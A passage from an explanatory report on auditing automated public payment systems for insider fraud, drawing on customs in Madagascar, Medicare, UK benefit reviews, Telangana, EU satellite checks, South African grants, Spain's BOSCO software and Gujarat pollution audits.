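The auditor also has to allow for the number of pairs. An inspector has only a 0.7 per cent chance of getting 22 or more of a broker's 200 declarations, but with 16 inspectors and 46 brokers there are 736 pairs, and about five would reach 22 by chance if every broker filed 200 declarations. A simple correction is to divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of pairs. For a 5 per cent risk across the whole port, each pair's risk can be at most 0.05/736, or 0.007 per cent, which raises the threshold from 22 declarations to 28. The pair with 40 is still far above the threshold.

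The test in Toamasina was less strict. It flagged 3.3 per cent of pairs, but up to about 1 per cent could have been flagged by chance alone, so some of the flagged pairs may have been innocent.

### Lenient inspectors

An inspector and a broker might be paired more often than chance can explain without any bribery, because they work on the same days or because the inspector specialises in the broker's goods. Chalendard and colleagues used a second method that allowed for the day of the week, the type of goods and other differences, and the share of suspect declarations hardly changed, at 10.1 per cent.

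They also ran the test on declarations where nobody had much reason to cheat. It flagged none of the declarations for imports that owed no tax, and 1 per cent of those from trusted companies, whose goods were not inspected.

The suspect declarations tended to have higher tax rates and lower stated prices than others, so an honest inspector would have examined them more closely. Instead, when an inspector's share of a broker's declarations was 10 percentage points higher than expected, clearance was about four hours faster and the inspector was 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average rate of 8 per cent. These differences remained when the researchers accounted for the inspectors' workload and for how often the inspector and broker had dealt with each other before.

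The port manager could reassign declarations by hand, but did so in only 6 per cent of cases. Most of the irregular pairings were already present in the software's initial assignment. An outside auditor noticed that somebody was using the IT administrator's account several times a day, although such an account is normally used for a few major changes a year. When the researchers showed the port manager their analysis, he acknowledged that manipulation was common.

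Nobody observed a bribe directly, but corruption explains this combination of findings much better than the alternatives do.

### The cost, and who caused it

Chalendard and colleagues estimated that the suspect declarations would have yielded 26 per cent more tax without the scheme. For the port as a whole, the loss was about 3 per cent of the taxes collected, or $2.3 million per half-year. The figures are rough because the researchers had to estimate the true value of the goods from the prices that exporting countries reported.

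In an average half-year, the two inspectors with the largest losses accounted for 55 per cent of the total, and five brokers for about 71 per cent. Yet the inspectors most involved in the scheme collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because the manipulation brought them the most valuable shipments. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, a summary by three of the researchers, says this made them harder to catch. A manager who ranked inspectors by average tax collected would have put some of the most corrupt near the top.

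### Moving the assignment outside customs

After seeing early results, the head of customs punished several inspectors and suspended the head of the IT department. On 18 November 2017, customs handed the assignment of inspectors to GasyNet, an outside company that already helped it with risk analysis. GasyNet used its own software to choose inspectors at random, and the over-frequent pairs almost disappeared.

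They returned about four months later. Staff in the customs IT department had found a way to keep some declarations from reaching GasyNet, so those declarations never entered the random draw.

GasyNet found these declarations by comparing each day's list of those it had assigned with the list of those that had cleared customs. Over the year, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2 per cent) cleared customs without passing through GasyNet. Comparing the lists is the same completeness check as matching a bank's payments with an agency's decisions.

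A statistical test of GasyNet's own records would not have uncovered the manipulation, because the manipulated declarations were missing from those records and the ones GasyNet had assigned still looked random.

Once the researchers had both lists, they could use the test to identify who was likely to have benefited. Of the withheld declarations, 36 per cent went to over-frequent pairs, often the same pairs as before the reform. Some of the rest probably came from brokers outside the scheme, whose declarations were withheld only because of when they filed. Relative to the usual price of the goods, prices on the withheld declarations were on average about 20 per cent lower than on the others.

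Tax revenue per declaration rose in the first months after the reform, but the gain did not last. Better IT infrastructure eventually helped customs stop the manipulation.

### The advantage of a known rule

This test is powerful because the auditor knows what distribution the authorised rule should produce. They can recognise that 40 declarations out of 200 are too many without examples of past corruption or a theory of how the insider operates.

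To escape the test, an insider has to keep the number of favoured cases small, since making them look ordinary doesn't help. An inspector who got 20 of a broker's 200 declarations would stay below the threshold of 28. But if this continued for two years, the inspector would have 80 of 800, when 50 would be normal. That excess is more than four standard deviations, enough to exceed the corrected threshold. Auditors should therefore repeat the test on data from longer periods.

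Similar tests would work in many places. According to Chalendard and colleagues, more than 100 customs agencies use the same software as Madagascar, with random assignment as its default, and 162 countries assign court cases to judges at random.

The invented agency could use such a test if it awarded its grants by lottery. Suppose 800,000 households qualify for 600,000 grants, with 8,000 households in each of 100 municipalities. Each municipality should then have about 6,000 winners, with a standard deviation of about 39. If someone rigged the lottery to give one municipality 1,200 extra grants, its total would be 31 standard deviations above the expected number.

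The test depends on the insider having something to gain from breaking the rule. If all the inspectors in Toamasina had taken bribes on the same terms, brokers would not have cared which one they got, and assignment could have been perfectly random despite the corruption.

### Systems without a known distribution

Most decisions are not random. Nobody knows in advance how many households in a municipality will meet the income limit, so an auditor has to estimate the normal number from other places or earlier periods. The table shows four common comparisons. Each can reveal manipulation, but the differences it finds can also have innocent explanations.

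| Comparison | What it might reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One municipality or supplier with its peers | A setting that favours the municipality, or a supplier that bills for nothing | More poverty in the area, or a specialist supplier |
| Bank accounts and addresses across cases | Invented applicants who share one account | A care home, a legal guardian or a shared house |
| Number of cases just below a limit with the number further below | Altered incomes, or contracts split to avoid a tender | People who work fewer hours to stay under the limit |
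| Approvals before and after a software release | A hidden bonus in the new version | A change in the law, or a corrected fault |

Peer comparison works best when the peers are alike. Medicare's models compare a provider's billing with that of others in the same region or specialty, according to Mondaq's *How Medicare Fraud Is Detected And Why It Still Goes Undetected*.

Shared details can connect cases that look unrelated. GAO describes several US hospices that had enrolled in Medicare at the same address, under different suite numbers, but didn't operate. An address check that treated each suite as a separate place would have missed the connection. Hospices often care for patients at home, so a small office alone would not have been suspicious.

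*Bunching* is an unusually large number of cases just on the favourable side of a limit. Suppose the invented agency's income limit is 25,000 euros, and it normally pays about 6,000 grants in each 500-euro income band near the limit. If the band just below the limit contains 7,200 grants, the excess is about 15 standard deviations, which is too large to be chance.

The excess could still come from people who deliberately keep their earnings below 25,000 euros. To check this, the auditor can obtain the same households' incomes directly from the tax register. If the register shows the same bunching, the applicants or their employers are responsible. If it shows higher incomes than the agency's database, someone has probably changed the figures inside the agency.

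Comparing results before and after a software release helps link a change in results to a change in the program. But a small diversion across the whole agency can take a long time to notice. If a new version approves 1,200 extra applications a year, the approval rate rises from 75 to 75.15 per cent. Even if approvals otherwise varied only by chance, the difference would take about 11 months to reach three standard deviations. If all the extra approvals were in one municipality, they would stand out within a week.

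The agency can get a clearer answer by running the old and new versions on the same applications. Differences in who applied then can't affect the comparison, and the auditor can examine each case where the two versions disagree.

### Most alarms are false

A good screening model can produce mostly false alarms if diversion is rare. Suppose the invented agency has a model that flags 90 per cent of diverted payments and only 1 per cent of sound ones. It would flag 1,080 of the 1,200 diversions and 5,988 of the 598,800 sound payments, so only 15 per cent of its flags would be right.

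This is the *base-rate problem*. There are so many sound payments that even a small share of them outnumbers the diversions. The table shows how much the result depends on the false alarm rate.

| Share of sound payments flagged | Diversions flagged | Sound payments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,080 | 29,940 | 3% |
| 1% | 1,080 | 5,988 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,080 | 599 | 64% |

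The last row is optimistic, because a model that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more diversions too.

A hit rate of 15 per cent may be good or bad, depending on what happens to the flagged cases. Reviewers who examined 7,068 flagged payments would find a diversion in about one in seven, compared with one in 500 if they chose payments at random. If each review took half a day, the agency would need about 16 full-time reviewers. But if the software stopped every flagged payment, it would withhold money from almost 6,000 entitled households.

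With an audit sensitivity of 0.2, the reviewers would confirm only 216 of the 1,080 flagged diversions. The apparent hit rate would be 3 per cent, and the agency might discard a good model because its reviewers missed most of the diversions.

In practice, nobody knows a model's true rates this precisely. An agency can only estimate how many diversions the model missed by also auditing a random sample of unflagged payments.

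### Medicare's 300 models

About half of organisations use anomaly detection against fraud, and a quarter use AI or machine learning, up from 18 per cent in 2024. These figures come from the *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), a survey by ACFE and the software company SAS. Fewer than 1 per cent of the ACFE members invited gave usable answers, so the figures may not represent organisations in general.

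Medicare is one of the largest users of these tests. In May 2026 the head of CMS's anti-fraud centre said it had about 500 staff for 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has 'longer leash' to fight fraud now*. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per employee per day. The centre ran about 250 models daily to decide which claims and providers to review more closely. By November it had more than 300, according to MeriTalk's *CMS and Student Aid Officials Detail Efforts to Stop Fraud Before Payment*. Investigators assess the alerts before deciding whether to act.

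CMS mainly uses the models to find suspicious providers, which is easier than judging single payments because a provider may submit thousands of claims, and a pattern becomes clearer with each one. Medical staff review less than 1 per cent of claims by hand before payment, according to GAO.

One algorithm compares newly enrolled providers with existing ones, and CMS then monitors suspicious newcomers for six months. ExecutiveGov's *Brandt* (2026) reports that CMS has removed about 67 per cent of the flagged providers for breaking its rules. This is a much higher hit rate than in the grant example, although breaking the rules does not always mean fraud.

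Other flags have led to mistakes. *Medicare's new approach to halting fraud is paying off* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece written from CMS's side, reports that the agency suspended 808 home health and hospice providers. Investigations upheld 80 per cent of the suspensions that providers challenged. CMS presents this as a success, but about one in five of the challenged suspensions did not hold up.

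The reported savings are hard to interpret. CMS put its Medicare savings at $41.9 billion for fiscal year 2025, or $22.30 for every dollar spent. By Sparrow's argument, a return this high could mean CMS still spends too little on controls.

Much of the reported savings is also an estimate of what would otherwise have been paid. GAO lists $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments that CMS said it prevented from 2022 to 2024, but about $10.5 billion of that was a projection of what suspended or removed providers would have received. Recovered overpayments came to $652 million, and manual reviews before payment stopped $27 million.

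It is also unclear how well the models suit their task. According to ExecutiveGov, a November 2026 GAO audit found that when CMS ranks weaknesses, it does not examine whether controls such as its Fraud Prevention System fit the risks they target.

### Benefit reviews in the United Kingdom

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions reviews Universal Credit claims that it thinks may be incorrect. Universal Credit is a benefit for people with low incomes or no work. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review may find overpayment, underpayment or possible fraud.

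Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports that the department conducts more than a million of these reviews a year. Claimants have 14 days to provide evidence, which may mean searching for documents several years old. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab in York say that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. At a million reviews a year, about 790,000 would find no payment error.

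To judge whether 21 per cent is a good result, DWP would need to compare it with the rate in a random sample of the same claims. If Universal Credit had the same 10 per cent error rate as Swedish parental benefit, DWP's selection would be only about twice as effective as random selection.

In October 2026 the department told Parliament that overall benefit fraud stood at 2.2 per cent, down from 3.0 per cent in 2021–22, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This figure does not answer the question here because it measures money, while the researchers counted reviews. Many small errors can affect a large share of claims but a small share of spending.

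DWP also told Parliament that it did not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a machine learning model to choose claims for review. The two statements are compatible, because a review is not yet a fraud investigation and a member of staff makes the decision. The distinction may not matter much to a claimant who has to find old bank statements within two weeks.

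The UK's DWP also plans to increase its counter-fraud staff from 4,700 to 16,600, according to The Straits Times' *Welfare fraud costs Britain $17 billion as Burnham vows crackdown*. Better screening doesn't necessarily reduce the need for staff, since someone has to examine the cases it flags.

### Fraudsters who adapt

Fraudsters change their behaviour once a model starts to catch them. Townhall's *CMS Stops $1.6 Billion in Fraudulent Medicare Lab Payments* (2026) describes a Texas laboratory that began billing Medicare in February 2026, apparently for tests it had not performed. After CMS refused $1.2 million of its claims, the laboratory changed its billing in early April to get around the controls. Analysts were still watching it and suspended its payments. Another laboratory submitted trial claims for two days in January and began billing in earnest in May.

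Some suppliers don't stay in business long enough to build up a suspicious history. Medical Economics reports that some new companies bill for a few expensive products at extreme volume, then dissolve. A model that compares this month's bills with last year's has no earlier bills for these companies, so it needs other information, such as a company's age or its links to earlier suspects.

An agency can't assume a model that caught 90 per cent of diversions last year will do so again. Insiders in particular may be able to read the model's criteria and adjust their scheme before the first payment. DWP keeps some criteria secret to protect the benefit system, but this makes it harder for claimants to find out why it chose them.

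An agency that buys its model from a company can itself face a similar difficulty. Jordan Burris of Socure, which sells identity checks, warned at a November event reported by MeriTalk that agencies may no longer know what is happening in their programmes if they can't see the information behind a supplier's decisions.

An agency should also consider who receives the flags, because better information is of limited use if the recipient is part of the scheme. In a randomised trial in Madagascar, customs inspectors received detailed comments on some high-risk declarations. According to the World Bank summary, they reported more fraud as a result, but tax revenue changed little, especially for the most valuable shipments.

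### Flags that repeat past suspicion

A model can also learn to flag the wrong people. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, earlier DWP tools flagged disproportionate numbers of older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The MP whose question DWP answered in October had also asked for referral and outcome rates by characteristics such as these, but DWP gave none.

The records used to train the model can cause this. Suppose the invented agency serves two groups of 300,000 households, and 0.2 per cent of the grants in each group are diversions. If officers audited 20,000 cases in one group and 5,000 in the other, perfect audits would find about 40 diversions in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained only on these diversions would treat the first group as four times as risky.

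If the agency then sends four times as many auditors to that group, they will again find four times as many diversions, which seems to confirm the model. The agency can avoid this by counting the cases it audited in each group as well as the diversions it found. Past audits may still mislead if officers chose the most suspicious cases in one group and ordinary cases in the other. Training the model on random audits avoids this problem.

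The agency can test for bias by comparing the share of sound payments that the model flags in each group. In the survey by ACFE and SAS, 75 per cent of respondents considered bias important when adopting AI, but only 18 per cent worked for organisations that tested their models for it.

### Diversion that is too evenly spread

An insider can also hide by spreading the diversion thinly. If the 1,200 diverted grants are divided equally among 100 municipalities, each gets only 12 extra. In the lottery example, that is about a third of a standard deviation, far too little to notice. Adding up the municipalities' counts would not help, because the agency still pays 600,000 grants in total.

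The grants may still have something else in common. If the altered software favours everyone who applied through a certain advice centre, an auditor can discover this by grouping applications by advice centre instead of municipality. The auditor can also group them by bank, employer, time of day or software version, but each additional comparison raises the chance of a false alarm and so requires a stricter threshold.

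Grouping will not work if the insider uses a list of 1,200 identity numbers that have nothing else in common. Each grant is then one ordinary-looking payment among 600,000, and the only sign that it is wrong may be that the household was not entitled to it.

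## Evidence from outside the system: recipients, payments and physical checks

To find out whether a household was entitled to its grant, an auditor needs evidence about the household itself. Suppose an insider lowers an applicant's recorded income from 31,000 euros to 18,000. The decision log will show 18,000, a re-run of the authorised program will approve the grant again, and a screening model will classify the household as an ordinary poor one, because all three checks rely on the same false number.

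The auditor needs evidence that would look different if the number were false, and that the insider couldn't change along with the number. A tax register can provide it, unless it is wrong too. The table shows three other sources.

| Outside source | What the auditor can ask | What the answer can reveal | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended recipient | Did you apply, and did the money arrive? | Stolen identities and replaced account numbers | Recipients who are part of the scheme |
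| The bank or supplier that handled the money | Who holds the account, and what else goes into it? | Many grants flowing to one person | Accounts that a thief opened in a stolen name |
| The physical world | Does the field, house or delivery exist? | Invented land and goods | A real field that the wrong person claims |

### Phone calls to farmers in Telangana

In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began paying about $0.9 billion to 5.7 million landholding farmers so they could buy seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. The state didn't have the farmers' bank details, so its agricultural officers handed out paper cheques at village meetings. Farmers who missed the meeting needed two officials' signatures to collect their cheques later.

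*Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) tested whether officers would deliver more of the cheques if they knew that somebody would ask the farmers about delivery. The state's commissioner of agriculture told 122 of the 498 officers, chosen at random, that a call centre would phone at least 100 farmers in their area, and that they and their superiors would see the results. The call centre interviewed 22,127 farmers across both groups, for about four minutes each. The researchers measured the effect with bank records of cashed cheques, which also covered farmers without a phone.

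In the areas without monitoring, 69 per cent of farmers cashed their cheque before the monsoon and 83 per cent did so eventually. Monitoring raised these shares by 2.4 and 1.3 percentage points. The second increase, which is imprecisely estimated (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.6 points), means that 7.8 per cent fewer farmers went without their money. About 17,800 more farmers received roughly $1 million in total. The calls cost $36,000, or 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered.

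The officers improved because they knew the calls were coming, not because of anything they learned from them. By the time the reports came out in July, farmers had already cashed 95 per cent of the cheques they would ever cash.

The monitoring had no measurable effect on bribes, but only 2 per cent of the farmers interviewed reported paying one, so there was little bribery to reduce. The experiment is good evidence that call-backs make officials more diligent, but much weaker evidence that they prevent theft.

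The interviews allowed a direct test for one kind of diversion, in which officers and bank staff secretly cash farmers' cheques. If this had happened, the banks would have recorded more cashed cheques than the farmers reported. The banks recorded slightly fewer, 73.6 per cent against 75.5 per cent, so there was no sign of such theft on a large scale.

### Calls from the invented agency's auditor

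The call centre in Telangana completed interviews with 48 per cent of the farmers it tried to reach. Suppose the invented agency's auditor completed interviews at the same rate, all 1,200 diverted grants used stolen identities, and every victim interviewed said that she had never applied. The audit sensitivity would then be 0.48, and the formula for random audits gives about 3,100 attempted calls for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one diversion. Even at 10 euros per attempt, the calls would cost only 31,000 euros.

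An auditor who phones recipients can't take the numbers from the applications, because a thief would enter his own number. The auditor also has to follow up with people who never answer, first by letter and then in person. If the auditor replaced them with people who pick up the phone, the invented recipients would drop out of the sample.

Many of the discrepancies would be innocent. In Telangana, farmers' answers disagreed with the bank records in 11.4 per cent of cases. At that rate, the invented agency's 1,500 or so completed calls would produce about 170 discrepancies, of which about three would be diversions. People probably make fewer mistakes about whether they applied for a grant than about whether they cashed a cheque by a certain date, but the auditor would still need to check each discrepancy against another source. Muralidharan and colleagues similarly concluded that their data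 were good enough to decide which officers to push harder, but perhaps not to suspend or promote anyone.

Calling recipients would not reveal a hidden setting that favoured one municipality, because the recipients there would truthfully say that they had applied and received the money.

### Accounts in a stolen name

A bank can tell an auditor whether an account belongs to the applicant. This exposes a thief who sends other people's grants to his own account, but not one who opens an account in the victim's name. In South Africa, fraudsters applied for a grant with other people's identity numbers and received the money in bank accounts under the same numbers, according to allAfrica. Although the bank's records are independent of the agency's database, the names on the account and the application would match because the fraudsters had given both institutions the same stolen identity.

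The bank may still have other useful information, such as whether the customer opened the account the week before applying or whether 30 account holders share a phone number.

Suppliers are less reliable witnesses to deliveries they were paid for. A company that invoiced for 400 school desks will confirm that it delivered them. The auditor should ask the school, or go there and count the desks.

### Checking fields by satellite

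The European Union pays much of its farm aid by the hectare, so a dishonest farmer might claim for land that nobody farms. Farmers mark their fields on a digital map and state what they grow. Since 2018, the national agencies that pay the aid have been able to check these claims against images from the EU's Copernicus Sentinel satellites, according to *European Court of Auditors*, a notice about a January 2020 report by the EU's auditors.

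An agency can use satellite images to check every field instead of sending inspectors to a sample of farms. A satellite passes over the same field every few days, and software compares the sequence of images with the crop the farmer declared and flags fields that don't fit. A wheat field turns green in spring, yellow in summer and bare after the harvest, while a car park stays grey all year. According to *EU Auditors look at new imaging technologies for monitoring the CAP*, the images are free and can help to verify farming activity, crop types and some ecological areas.

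Satellite images also help protect against tampering by insiders. Staff at a paying agency can alter the comparison software but not the satellite archive, so anyone who knows a field's boundaries can repeat the check.

The EU's auditors found that agencies had made slower progress in using satellites to check environmental and climate requirements than area-based payments. Agriland reports that in 2019 no paying agency used this monitoring for environmental conditions or rural development schemes. One reason, according to EU Reporter, is that Sentinel data alone are not enough to check some of the requirements.

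The method has spread since then. In Italy, automatic satellite monitoring now covers all area-based farm aid, according to ARC2020's *The CAP Seen from Space*. But the software often has trouble interpreting irregular plots, small hedges and tree shadows. It then returns an "indeterminate outcome", and the farmer is asked for evidence, such as geotagged photographs.

Irregular plots are hard to check in satellite images partly because a larger share of their pixels lie along the edge, where a pixel may include part of a hedge or a neighbour's crop. The sharpest Sentinel images have pixels 10 metres across. A square field of one hectare covers 100 pixels, of which 36 lie along the edge. A strip 20 metres wide and 500 metres long has the same area, but all 100 of its pixels lie along the edge.

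Even a perfect satellite image shows that wheat is growing but not who planted it. Someone who claims aid for a neighbour's field will pass the satellite check. The agency can catch this if the neighbour claims the same field. If the neighbour doesn't, the agency has to consult the land register or ask him.

### Two students and 300,000 identity numbers

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant paid 370 rand a month to about eight million people in 2024. Applicants needed little more than an identity number and a phone. That year Joel Cedras and Veer Gosai, two first-year computer science students, found that anyone could use the grant agency's public website to check whether an application existed for a given identity number.

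GroundUp's *We discovered massive fraud in SASSA's grant system* describes how the students queried 300,000 possible identity numbers for people born in February 2005. The site didn't limit the rate of queries, so they could send 700 a minute and finish in about seven hours. They found 74,931 applications. The national statistics office had counted 82,097 births that month, so about 91 per cent of people born then appeared to have applied.

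They then checked 1,000 identity numbers for people born on 1 January of each year from 1960 to 2006. The average application rate was 52 per cent, but it was about 90 per cent for those born from 2002 onwards, who had turned 18 since the grant began.

High youth unemployment could explain part of this difference, so the students asked 60 people they knew on campus. Of these, 58 had an active application in their name, and 56 said they had never applied. The sample was small and far from random, and students may be less likely than other young people to apply for themselves, so the result can't show what share of all applications was false. But it is very hard to find an innocent explanation for it. The birth statistics had suggested that something was wrong, and the students' survey indicated that applications had been filed in people's names without their involvement.

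A false application doesn't always lead to a payment. The students found that the agency had paid grants in their names several times, though neither had received any money. They couldn't see how often this had happened to others.

After the students briefed a parliamentary committee, it asked the minister to investigate (Parliament of South Africa, 2024). In February 2025, Parliament reported that the investigators had rated the threat to the grant as medium (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). They found weaknesses in the one-time codes that applicants used to log in, and found that several applicants could share a phone number. But Geffen (2024), in *Investigation into social grant fraud is a flop*, objected that the results presented to Parliament in November 2024 left out how many false applications had succeeded, and that the investigators had never met the students.

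Victims had complained before the students went public. One parent wrote to GroundUp that in May 2024 she had told the agency about an application in her daughter's name. The agency asked for photographs of the daughter's identity card, and then she heard nothing more. A single complaint may look like one stolen identity to the official handling it, but counting such complaints by the victim's year of birth, which requires no computer science, might have revealed the pattern.

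### Civio and the BOSCO software

Outsiders can also find faults in the rule a system applies. Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. An employee of the electricity company enters the applicant's details into BOSCO, a government program that checks them against official records and returns a green or red flag. The company has to follow the flag, which comes with no explanation.

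Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public institutions, found the faults in BOSCO while helping people apply. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) recounts that the group published its own app in 2018 to guide people through the complicated rules, worked with the government on errors in the official software, and requested the source code. Civio told the courts that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and required a form of consent from large families that was not in the regulations.

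Civio knew the regulations and could compare them with what happened to applicants. *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2024) systematically uses a similar comparison to test online tools that check whether people qualify for benefits. The tester turns the written rules into a separate program, runs a large set of realistic households through both the program and the tool, and examines every case where the results differ. The method works for rules with only one possible interpretation, such as an income limit. It does not require access to the tool's code, but it would probably miss a tool that favoured a few identity numbers, because the test households would not include those numbers.

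The government gave Civio the technical specification and test results but withheld the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. The courts accepted that publishing the code would infringe the state's copyright and help attackers reach databases with tax records and details of disability or domestic violence.

In September 2025 Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, ruled in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) that the government must provide the code. It accepted that disclosure can make a program's weaknesses more dangerous, but reasoned that this is true of any program, so treating the risk as decisive would prevent anyone from ever obtaining source code. The code contained no personal data, and outside scrutiny might reveal weaknesses in time to fix them. The court also noted that no independent authority supervised such programs, and suggested that a confidentiality agreement could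 reduce the risk of misuse.

Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says the ruling will allow Civio to look for further errors. The ruling is an important precedent, but it came almost seven years after Civio complained to the transparency council in November 2018. Even with the code, Civio would have to verify that the government runs that version on correct data.

### Who complains

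The BOSCO errors harmed people who wanted a discount and had a reason to ask why they didn't get it. Someone who receives money by mistake has no reason to ask about it, and an invented recipient can't complain.

| What went wrong | Who might notice | Reason to complain |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses an entitled household | The household | Strong, if it knows the rule |
| Diverted grants push an entitled household below the cutoff | The household, but its own score is correct | Weak |
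| Someone replaces an account number | The household waiting for the money | Strong |
| Someone applies in another person's name | The real person, once she finds out | Strong |
| The software pays a household that is not entitled | The household | None |
| Someone invents a recipient | Nobody | None |

Suppose the invented agency wrongly refuses 1,200 households and wrongly pays another 1,200. If 5 per cent of the first group complain and 0.1 per cent of the second report the error, the agency will receive 60 complaints and about one report of a wrong payment. Managers who relied only on these messages would conclude that wrong refusals were about 50 times as common as wrong payments, when the two were equally common.

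The number of complaints doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Sixty complaints could come from 1,200 wrong refusals if 5 per cent of people complain, or from 120 if half do. The share who complain can be very low. Muralidharan and colleagues note that India's subsidised food programme registered only 8,292 complaints from 2012 to 2016, although it serves hundreds of millions of people and about 32 per cent of the food doesn't reach its intended recipients.

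People complain less if they don't know what has happened. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could accuse people of fraud without staff looking at the case. When an employer reported a worker's wages for a quarter, MiDAS could spread them evenly over its weeks, so a worker who earned $6,500 in the first half of the quarter and then lost her job would seem to have earned $500 a week while claiming benefits. MiDAS sent questions to claimants' online accounts, which many had stopped using, and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and concluded that about 93 per cent were wrong.

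Phoning the employer to ask which weeks the worker had been there could have settled many of these cases. Instead, the system compared the wages it had assumed with the claim and counted the difference as evidence.

In Australia's aged-care system, assessors met older people and entered their findings into a tool, which calculated how much support each person would get. The assessors were well placed to object to a result but could not override it, and 834 requests for review followed. That number alone is not a measure of how often the tool was wrong, because some people will have accepted a bad result and others will have challenged a correct one. If the tool had required assessors to record whether they agreed with each result, the government would have had an outside opinion on every decision, including those that nobody challenged.

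Complaints are more useful for locating a fault than for measuring it. Ten complaints from widows, for example, suggest what to look for in the code, and an auditor can then search all the decisions for the same fault. A lack of complaints is evidence only against errors that somebody would notice and want to report.

### Notices and published figures

An agency can learn more from complaints by telling people what it has done in their name. Suppose someone uses stolen identities to divert 1,200 grants from the invented agency. The audit office takes the names from the bank's payment list and the addresses from the population register. It writes to tell each person that the agency has paid a grant in their name, and asks them to call if they didn't apply.

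If only 5 per cent of the victims respond, the audit office can expect 60 reports. The chance of at least one report passes 50 per cent once 14 victims have been sent letters. At three or four diverted grants a day, that takes about four days, plus the time in the post. Letters to all 600,000 recipients might cost 600,000 euros. Writing to a random fifth of them would cost 120,000 euros, and the office could still expect 12 reports.

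The thief must not be able to redirect the letters. If the agency sent them to the email addresses on the application forms, the thief would receive all 1,200.

A detailed refusal letter helps in a similar way. If it says that BOSCO counted a widow as married, she can spot the mistake, which she couldn't do from a red flag alone.

Published totals let people who have no case of their own check the system. If South Africa's grant agency had published the number of applications by month of birth, anyone could have compared it with the birth statistics without querying individual identity numbers. Such totals reveal little about any one person if the agency leaves out very small groups. In procurement, an agency can usually publish the winner, price and criteria of each contract, so that competitors can check them.

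### The burden on honest claimants

All of these checks burden honest people, some with a few minutes on the phone and others with far more. In 2026 South Africa's grant agency stepped up its reviews to remove people who were not entitled to grants. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that the agency suspended payments to lawful recipients without warning and that thousands had to queue before dawn to prove who they were. The agency replied that it could not protect the system if it avoided reviews because they were inconvenient, according to SAnews' *SASSA steps up grant controls* (2026).

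The agency does have to check, but its results are hard to judge. According to Bizcommunity's *Most social grant fraud involves officials, not beneficiaries, report says*, the finance minister said that stricter checks had led to reviews of about 292,000 grants and the cancellation of about 34,600. The Institute for Economic Justice, a South African research group, argues that many of the people who lost grants had simply not completed the review.

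Cancelling grants when recipients fail to send documents can harm more entitled households than the diversion did, even if few of them fail to reply. Suppose the invented agency asks all 600,000 recipients for documents and cancels the grant of anyone who doesn't answer. If 1 per cent of the entitled households are ill, away or unable to find the papers, almost 6,000 will lose their grant, five times the number of diverted grants. The check may also miss thieves with forged documents, who will probably reply on time.

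Outside data can also be misread. South Africa's automated income check scans applicants' bank accounts, but according to the institute, it can't tell income from child maintenance, gifts or loans. Context, a news service of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, describes a street vendor with six children whose application failed more than half a dozen times because the check identified a source of income.

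Bank checks also raise privacy concerns. May (2026) warns in *Digital Profiteers (Part 3)* that South Africa's reliance on banks and other private companies to verify recipients puts recipients' data at risk. An agency that only needs to confirm who owns an account can send the bank a name and account number and get back a yes or no, without seeing the customer's purchases.

The South African checks also focus on claimants, who may not commit most of the fraud. The institute found that about 75 per cent of the 2,658 grant fraud cases reported to the police between 2014 and 2025 involved officials, employees or contractors. The true share could be lower, because fraud by claimants may be harder to detect or less likely to reach the police. Asking a pensioner whether her grant arrived takes her about a minute and might expose an official who diverts it, which demanding her bank statements will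 not do.

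## Who audits, with what powers, and how fast payments stop

An auditor who finds a diverted grant has to report it, and somebody then has to stop the next payment. Neither is likely if the agency under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides what to do with the findings. Economists have used random assignment to measure the effects of auditing factories, village roads and town halls. None of these studies involved automated decisions, but they provide good evidence on how an auditor's position affects the result.

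### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

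Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards had largely failed. Audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at randomly chosen factories. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the 473 factories in the study were in this group. The new system made four changes:

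1. The factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which covered the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the readings were.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a factory complied with the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced such false readings by 80 per cent. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

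Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Because the factories received all four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### Village roads in Indonesia

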